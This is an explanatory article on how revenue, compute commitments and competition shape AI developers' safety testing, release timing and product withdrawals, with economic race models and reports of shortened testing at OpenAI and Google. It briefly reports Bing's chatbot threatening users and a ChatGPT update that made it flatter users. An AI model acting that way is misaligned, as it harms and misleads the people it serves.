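# Commercial pressure on AI developers: how it affects safety decisions, release dates and the withdrawal of products

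## How AI developers earn money, approve releases and withdraw products

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Several times a year, each has to decide whether a new model is ready for customers. Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue and competition on that decision. Critics say it has led developers to cut safety tests short and to keep harmful products running. The developers mostly reply that they test before every release, and that they find the faults those tests miss by giving users early access to a model in limited form.

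The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few firms can afford to train one, and those firms sell fairly similar products. Customers compare new models within days of release, so a company's leaders may expect even a short delay to be expensive.

### Revenue and the computing bill

Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a better version of a chatbot than the free one. Software developers connect their programs to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Larger businesses sign contracts, some priced per employee and some with a minimum spend. Advertising is the newest source of revenue. According to American Bazaar, OpenAI was planning in January 2026 to put advertisements into ChatGPT for some users in the United States.

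AI companies differ in how much of their revenue comes from businesses and how much from consumers. Businesses paying by use provided about $13.1 billion of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took in during the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). OpenAI built its business on consumers, but business customers' share of its revenue reportedly passed half in the third quarter of 2026 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). These differences probably affect what each company is tempted to do, because a firm that charges by the token gains when its model does more work, while one that sells subscriptions and advertisements gains when people keep coming back to talk.

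Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI. It took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

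OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. The figure is rough, because OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates it, and Blake reported that an earlier revision from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly reflected accounting. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly".

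The *Journal* partly attributed the stall to a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If that is right, revenue responds very quickly to the quality of a release. This gives a company a reason to release models quickly, before a rival's better model takes its customers, but not so quickly that a disappointing model drives them away.

Costs change far more slowly than revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in a post that American Bazaar quoted that "securing world-class compute requires commitments made years in advance." Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI, which is still privately held, did not break it down by contract.

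Anthropic had to disclose much more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. As of 30 September 2026 it had committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the first twelve months. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 the payments average about $116 billion a year, which Anthropic could not meet from present revenue even if it had no other costs.

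Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the company's first filing and found that 70% by value were non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported. In June 2026, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic only about $10.8 billion in future. Anthropic concluded in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum, which would narrow the gap between its commitments and theirs.

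Developers also need growth because revenue from each model funds the next. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. OpenAI's Friar wrote in *The work now within reach* that "revenue from growing use funds the next generation of research and infrastructure". Meanwhile, prices are falling. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

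A safety delay of a month would not bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it raised a further $81.3 billion in a record share sale, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, against a projected cash burn of $45 billion for 2026. But the companies' commitments make several years of fast growth part of the plan, so delaying a release or withdrawing a product is a departure from it.

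### From training to release

Before releasing a model, a company trains it on an enormous amount of text and other data for weeks or months, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Research managers and the executives who allocate computing power can stop a training run. They sometimes do, usually because the results are poor.

Safety tests start on early versions and continue until shortly before release. Staff and hired outsiders try to make the model misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming, and measure whether it could help someone carry out attacks such as cyberattacks. Some developers also give early access to outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Testers can raise concerns but normally can't veto a release. A bad enough result may oblige the company, under its own rules, to do more work.

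A group of safety and policy staff checks the results against the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs, and advises management. At OpenAI, this group is called the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership decides after hearing its recommendation. Much of the material reviewed later appears in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release.

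The executive decision therefore matters most. The chief executive or a delegate can release the model, delay it or send it back for more safeguards. Only the board has higher authority. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board, with a committee on safety and security, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects most of the board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. But boards depend on management for most of what they know about a model, so they are better placed to stop a release that is already controversial than to notice one that should be controversial.

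The company then chooses how widely to release the model. It can give it to every customer, or the whole public, at once (a general release), or start with a small chosen group and add others later (a staged release). Managers can halt a staged release between stages with relatively little disruption, because few people depend on the product yet. For a modest update, the company may run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing their reactions.

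After release, staff monitor complaints, misuse and technical failures. Engineers can often reverse a faulty update within hours, but executives again decide whether to switch off a whole model. Outsiders can also intervene. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The people who know most about a model's faults can rarely stop its release on their own. The chief executive can, but also answers to investors for revenue. Anyone who raises a safety objection therefore usually has to persuade someone who is weighing it against money, though we cannot infer from this how any single decision was made.

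### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal ranges from undoing a recent update to shutting down a model permanently. In a rollback, the company replaces the released version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. A restriction leaves the product running but removes or limits a feature. For example, Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot at five turns in February 2023.

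Suspending a model or feature means switching off access with the aim of restoring it later. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate ones, and began restoring it that August. Retirement ends access permanently and is often routine. For example, OpenAI ended software developers' access to its older GPT-3 models in January 2024, after six months' notice, because it had newer models to sell.

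All of this assumes the model runs on computers the developer or its partners control. Some developers publish open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run. These developers can remove the files from their own websites but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023

The best-known episode of hurried release in the industry, and one of the earliest, began when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. Friar (2026) writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that people took it up "on a scale that no one predicted". Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had limited it to small trials. In December 2022 its executives were still telling staff that Google's reputation required it to move more cautiously than a start-up. The same month *The New York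 Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about the competitive purpose, telling *The Verge* that people should know "we made them dance", meaning Google. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a single day. Bing's chatbot declared love to a *Times* journalist and threatened other users, and Microsoft imposed its cap on conversations ten days after the launch. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

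### What outsiders can know about a decision

Executives are seldom this frank, so outsiders mostly have to work out how a release decision was made from company documents, news reports based on insiders' accounts, and allegations in court.

Company documents, such as system cards, safety frameworks and prospectuses, are good evidence of what a company did and when, and some carry legal penalties for false statements. These documents are weaker evidence of why the company acted, because it writes them for a particular reader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and judged that the company had played down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. Anthropic might well emphasize both when writing for regulators.

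Insiders can reveal disagreements that would not appear in any official document. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing employees and internal documents, that a senior Google manager had overruled a risk review that found Bard was not ready. The manager replied that the decision had not been one person's, and that senior leaders had seen the analysis and approved a limited, experimental launch. Both accounts may be true. Such reporting can establish that someone objected and who heard the objection, but insiders choose what to pass on, some have left on bad terms, and readers usually cannot see the documents.

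Court allegations need the most care. A complaint is one side's account, and an American judge who lets a case proceed at an early stage has only assumed that the alleged facts are true. Lawsuits become more useful later, when each side can force the other to hand over internal messages and testify under oath. This sometimes produces the best evidence of what managers knew, but many cases settle before that happens.

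Even a full set of internal messages might not settle whether competition caused a release. If it did, the company would have waited longer or tested more without rivals, but nobody can observe what it would have done. Google in 2022 and 2023 offers about the best comparison one can hope for, because the company and its technology stayed much the same while a competitor appeared, and Google became less cautious within weeks. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that the public wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. A company might reasonably release sooner after learning this, even if it did not fear a rival.

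AI companies' general statements about competition make it hard to deny that they consider their rivals, but don't show that rivalry decided any particular release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in early 2026 so that its commitment to delay depends partly on whether it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own.

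It is just as hard to tell why a company shows restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, Axios reported. Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but it may have gained customers. A company that holds back a model could likewise be protecting the public, its own reputation or a scarce supply of computing power, and quite possibly its executives could not say how much each reason mattered.

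## Why competition can bring release dates forward: the economic models

Economists use models of simplified markets to compare what a profit-seeking firm would do with and without a competitor. They cannot make this comparison directly, because a real release cannot be rerun without the rivals. The models show which conditions would make rushing a release profitable, but not why a particular company released a product when it did.

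### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms each have a model that is almost ready, in a market worth 100 (all numbers here are invented for illustration). If both firms release at the same time, whether early or late, each gets half. If one releases early while the other waits, the early firm gets 70 and the late one 30. A model released early has a 10% chance of a serious failure, compared with 2% for a model released late, after more testing. A failure costs the firm responsible 100 in lost customers, repairs and legal bills.

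A firm's expected payoff is its market share minus the chance of failure times the cost of failure. If both firms wait, each expects 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 48. If both release early, each expects 50 − 0.10 × 100 = 40. If only one releases early, it expects 70 − 0.10 × 100 = 60, and the firm that waits expects 30 − 0.02 × 100 = 28.

| One firm's payoff | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
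| Firm waits | 48 | 28 |
| Firm releases early | 60 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm gains 12 by releasing early. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 40, though each would have got 48 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would still gain 12 by breaking it. Competition is the only cause of the rush in this game, since a firm that had the whole market to itself would expect 98 from waiting and 90 from rushing.

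The reason lies in two quantities. Releasing early brings the firm an extra 20 of market value in either case (70 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 30). It also raises the chance of failure by 8 percentage points, which costs 0.08 × 100 = 8 on average. In general, a firm rushes when

G > (p_early − p_late) × L

where G is the market value it gains by releasing early, p_early and p_late are the chances of failure, and L is the firm's own loss from a failure. With these numbers, the balance tips at L = 20 / 0.08 = 250.

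If the loss rises to 300, a firm whose rival waits expects 44 from waiting and 40 from rushing. If the rival rushes, the firm expects 24 from waiting and 20 from rushing. Waiting is better by 4 in both cases, so both firms wait, even though the reward for going first has not changed.

L covers only what the firm itself loses. Suppose each failure also costs other people 400, for example because criminals used the model to defraud them. With L back at 100, the firms' payoffs are unchanged, so both still rush. Rushing instead of waiting raises the expected harm to outsiders from 16 (two firms, each with a 2% chance of causing a loss of 400) to 80. That is an increase of 64, compared with the 16 that the firms together lose by rushing.

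The game probably understates the benefits of early release, because in it customers gain nothing from having the product sooner and the firms learn nothing from watching people use it. The firms also choose only once, so neither can respond to the other. The published models relax some of these assumptions.

### More firms and bigger prizes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. If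 there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

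The risk of disaster is higher when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to keep it. With the same numbers, two such teams have about a 67% chance of disaster. These results assume a single winner, which fits a contest for a decisive technology better than it fits chatbots, whose makers share the market and release new versions several times a year.

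Dividing an industry among more firms has a similar effect in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide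 region".

The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether it also makes success more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, the extra resources may improve safety.

Developers can rush because they are competing or because they disregard harm to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these causes by modelling three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all three on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing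 the commercial contest, while each developer still ignores most of the danger it creates, closes over 90% of that gap. This share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65%.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that developers in the model would race that fast. The model therefore cannot show that developers do race, only how strong rivalry would have to be if they did. Its finding about unilateral restraint is more useful here. When one developer slows down, the others slow down too, but by less, so the world gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

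### Choosing a release date

Executives usually face a narrower choice between selling a nearly finished product now and testing it further. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice with two firms and two periods. Each firm's product is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with the whole market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses L on an unsafe one. Each firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Tests catch an unsafe product with probability β. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival enters.

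Suppose first that tests are perfect, and that releasing without them loses money on average. The expected loss is λL − (1 − λ), and the two firms together would do best to wait. But the expected reward for releasing first is the extra market share, k − ½, times the chance that both products are safe (if both periods count equally). Both firms rush if this reward exceeds the expected loss, and both wait if it is less than half the loss. In between, each firm rushes only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

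A small change in risk can determine whether firms rush or wait. If L = 9 and k = 0.7, again for illustration, and the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, the reward for going first is about 0.18. If the chance of an unsafe product is 11%, the expected loss is 0.10 and both firms rush. At 14% the loss is 0.40 and both wait. At 12% the loss is 0.20 and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so a rumour that a rival is about to launch might be enough to start the rush.

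When tests are imperfect, competition can delay a release as well as hasten it, which the simple two-firm game rules out. If the two products are similar and tests miss many faults, each firm can learn about its own product from its rival's release, so each may hold back in the hope that the other goes first. Both can then release later than would suit them jointly. In the cases Choi and colleagues worked through, the firms rush when the risk is low and wait too long when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither would release early even if the two could coordinate.

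*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two firms that can each choose any release date. It assumes that an AI system's quality improves over time, but more and more slowly, and that the harm it would do falls. A firm without rivals releases when the percentage growth in the product's value has fallen to the rate at which the firm discounts future earnings. In Qi's example, where the first firm to release takes 70% of the market, a lone firm would release at time 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, the earliest time at which releasing first is as profitable as following later. So rivalry causes nearly all of the early release, and disregard for outsiders accounts only for the gap between 2.64 and 2.40. Adding more firms brings the date further forward.

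Two of Qi's conclusions do not follow from the model. The first is that both firms release at time 0.38. By the paper's formulas, a firm whose rival released then would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so it would wait. It is more plausible that one firm would release early and the other late. The second is that a compulsory waiting period would backfire if firms could not improve a model during it, because they would submit worse models sooner. But an equal delay for both firms reduces all their payoffs by the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to hurry.

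### When rivals can slow down together

Real companies watch each other and can change their plans. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to find out when they could slow down without government intervention. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had made this question topical. In the model, each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

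Whether two firms race depends on the rate of disaster when both are racing. Below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm can be trusted to hold back, so they race. Above (1 − g)α, joint restraint is stable and permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the two thresholds, either joint restraint or permanent racing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer joint restraint to racing, but they would keep to the pace of safety knowledge only if they trusted each other.

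Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range restraint survives only when the lag is short. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals makes restraint harder. Their teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make a team more reckless, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is holding back.

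This kind of restraint depends on the risk of a disaster large enough to ruin both companies. A chatbot that harmed some of its users would probably not ruin even its own maker, so fear of a shared disaster is unlikely to slow the release of ordinary consumer products.

### Reputation, liability and customers who pay for safety

A firm will delay a release if its own loss from a failure would be large enough, and damage to its reputation is one of several things that can increase that loss. The error in Bard's advertisement caused a sharp fall in the share price of Google's parent company, though Google still opened Bard to the public the next month. Reputation probably works best against faults that customers notice quickly and can trace to a product. It is a weaker check on harm that builds up over months or falls on people who are not customers.

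Liability makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders. In the two-firm game, a firm that had to pay for the 400 of outside harm would face a loss of 500 instead of 100, and would wait. Choi and colleagues calculate that the ideal liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of the firm's profit. This is less than the full harm because a firm that paid for all the harm from a bad product, without collecting all the benefit of a good one, would be too cautious.

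Even ideal liability leaves each firm with a reason to get ahead of the other. In Qi's example, charging firms for the harm they cause delays release only from 0.38 to 0.78. Liability is weaker in practice because a company cannot pay more than it owns and victims may struggle to prove that a model caused their loss.

Customers can also demand safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If the model gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The agencies therefore pay for safety, either by training the model further themselves or by paying higher fees for a safer one. Competition generally makes them invest more than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take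 customers from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over fees and keeps only part of the value its safety work creates.

If Tsoy is right, the incentive should be stronger at Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, than at a company that depends on consumer subscriptions. But Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether rival developers would compete on safety or on speed. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. And a business pays to avoid accidents that hurt it, but has little reason to care whether the same AI model helps a criminal attack someone else.

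### Releasing early in order to learn

Some early releases may make sense even without competition, because users find faults that testers miss. The model of Choi and colleagues includes this argument. With the earlier numbers, a 12% chance that the product is unsafe and a loss of 9 if it is, a firm with no rival would still release in the first period if its tests caught fewer than about 81% of unsafe products. An early release alone is therefore not evidence of competitive pressure.

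The calculation assumes that the firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, preventing further harm. Choi and colleagues note that if it cannot, the information gained from releasing is worth nothing to the firm. Switching costs, meaning what customers lose by moving to another product, may make the problem worse because they increase the reward for releasing first and may make withdrawal harder. The people harmed by the release may not be the ones who benefit from what the firm learns.

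A company can learn a lot from a small release. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A leak can cut a limited release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the model files, but the files leaked after 12 days. Competition can also shorten a staged release. In an extension of Qi's model, the limited stages become fewer and shorter as the first-mover advantage grows, because a firm that starts small gives up more customers.

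The argument from learning therefore supports early release to a few people much better than early release to everyone. It also weakens as models become capable of serious damage.

### Evidence that would test the models

Researchers can fit the rushing rule to almost any release date if they choose a value for the firm's loss after the fact, so to test the rule they would have to measure its parts separately. They could use customer records to measure how much market value a firm gains by going first, and for how long. The evidence so far is ambiguous. The stall in OpenAI's revenue after GPT-6.2 suggests that customers move quickly. But customers who leave that easily may also come back for a better model. If so, a head start would not last, and the reward for rushing would be smaller than in the economic models.

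The effect of testing on failures is harder to measure. Researchers could compare the faults found after release in models tested for long and short periods. But companies may spend the most time testing the models that worry them most, which could make longer testing appear to cause failures.

Laboratory games can show how players respond to a given set of rewards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a race where each company chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it 1.4 more per round whatever the rival does, but exposes it to a growing private risk. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people varied more. Executives may well vary too, but most of the economic models give every firm the same aims.

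Release dates are at best suggestive evidence that competition affects timing. Qi predicts that releases will cluster, and points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks. But releases could also cluster because similar chips reach every company at the same time.

A better test would use an unexpected change in a rival's plans, such as a one-month launch delay. If a company then postpones its own launch and spends the month on safety tests, competition was probably setting the date. If it releases on the original day, the pressure more likely came from elsewhere, such as investors or computing costs, or the company may have thought the model was ready. Researchers would need the planned dates and testing schedules from before the rival's announcement, and companies rarely publish these.

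## Shortened safety testing at OpenAI and Google, 2024 to 2025

The claim that commercial deadlines have cut safety testing short rests mainly on two news reports. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* outlined OpenAI's testing schedule for GPT-4o, the model it had put into ChatGPT that May, and a *Financial Times* report followed in April 2025. The claim is at least partly right. OpenAI gave some testers much less time than before, and its leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before the tests began. It is harder to establish that the testing got worse, and nobody has yet shown that a fault missed for lack of time later hurt anyone.

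### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the *Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet the launch date. One said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fitted the tests into a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the product before testing began.

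A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week and admitted that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He described several weeks of preparation, with dry runs and human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further work. She also said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

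The representative also said that he and executives including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed on a fallback plan in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Under this plan, a bad result would not have delayed the launch. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

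The *Post*'s report is unusually good evidence that a launch date determined the time for testing, because a company representative conceded it. It is weaker evidence that competition determined the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that its leaders had Google in mind, but the *Post* did not report why they chose the date. Staff also expected the model to pass the tests. That might justify a short test, but it might equally have made people less inclined to look hard for problems.

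### The Superalignment team's computing power

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a few days after the launch. He had co-led Superalignment, a team the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. In posts on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company.

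OpenAI had publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that share. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One of the six said nobody had explained how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but by then it had disbanded the team that was supposed to use the chips. Even 5% a year would have been a modest commitment, because the promise excluded the computing power OpenAI added after July 2023.

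Office politics may explain part of the shortage, which Leike blamed on products. Five sources told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever lost his influence. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed since the team began.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike, writing, "We need to keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control later ones, so the two sides disagreed partly about which safety work was worth doing. Superalignment did long-term research and was not responsible for the GPT-4o tests, so its shortage of chips is evidence of OpenAI's priorities but doesn't show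 whether those tests were adequate.

Nearly all these accounts are anonymous, for a financial reason. Employees leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

### From six months to days

Eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounted that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had undergone six months of testing, and that the sources said OpenAI was now hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI released its newest model, o3, five days after the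 *Financial Times* report appeared. Some testers had less than a week with it, and one called the hurry "reckless", in a passage quoted in Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Within days OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to provide for automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, supplemented by deeper reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

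The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the change. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the time before its release altering the model as well as testing it. By 2025 the company had also tested several reasoning models similar to o3, so it had methods ready. But about half of the time between GPT-4's training and its release came before the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI had little reason to fear that a competitor would release a chatbot first. The shorter testing periods are consistent with growing competition, but experience and automation would have shortened them too.

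At least one outside tester had more than a few days with o3. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, received o3 three weeks before release, according to Swan. That was longer than it had with GPT-4.5, which METR said at the time it had received one week before the model's release in February 2025. In both cases OpenAI supplied an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before the model was finished.

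### Models released before their safety reports

It is easier to verify that a safety document is missing than to verify how long testing took. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, released two days later, did better on many benchmarks, but OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have held it back. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

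Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These pledges were voluntary, though some American states later began to require such reports by law. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The article also noted that OpenAI had published the card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool.

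Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. It denied having broken any commitment, saying that the model was still a "preview" and that a full technical report would come once the final version was available to everyone. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it dropped that promise from the introduction. A longer report appeared in late June.

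The "preview" label is a poor excuse for the delay. The public could already use the model, and Google was offering it widely to American college students, so any harm could have begun in March. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers asked Google in August 2025 to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google replied that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5, but did not say when.

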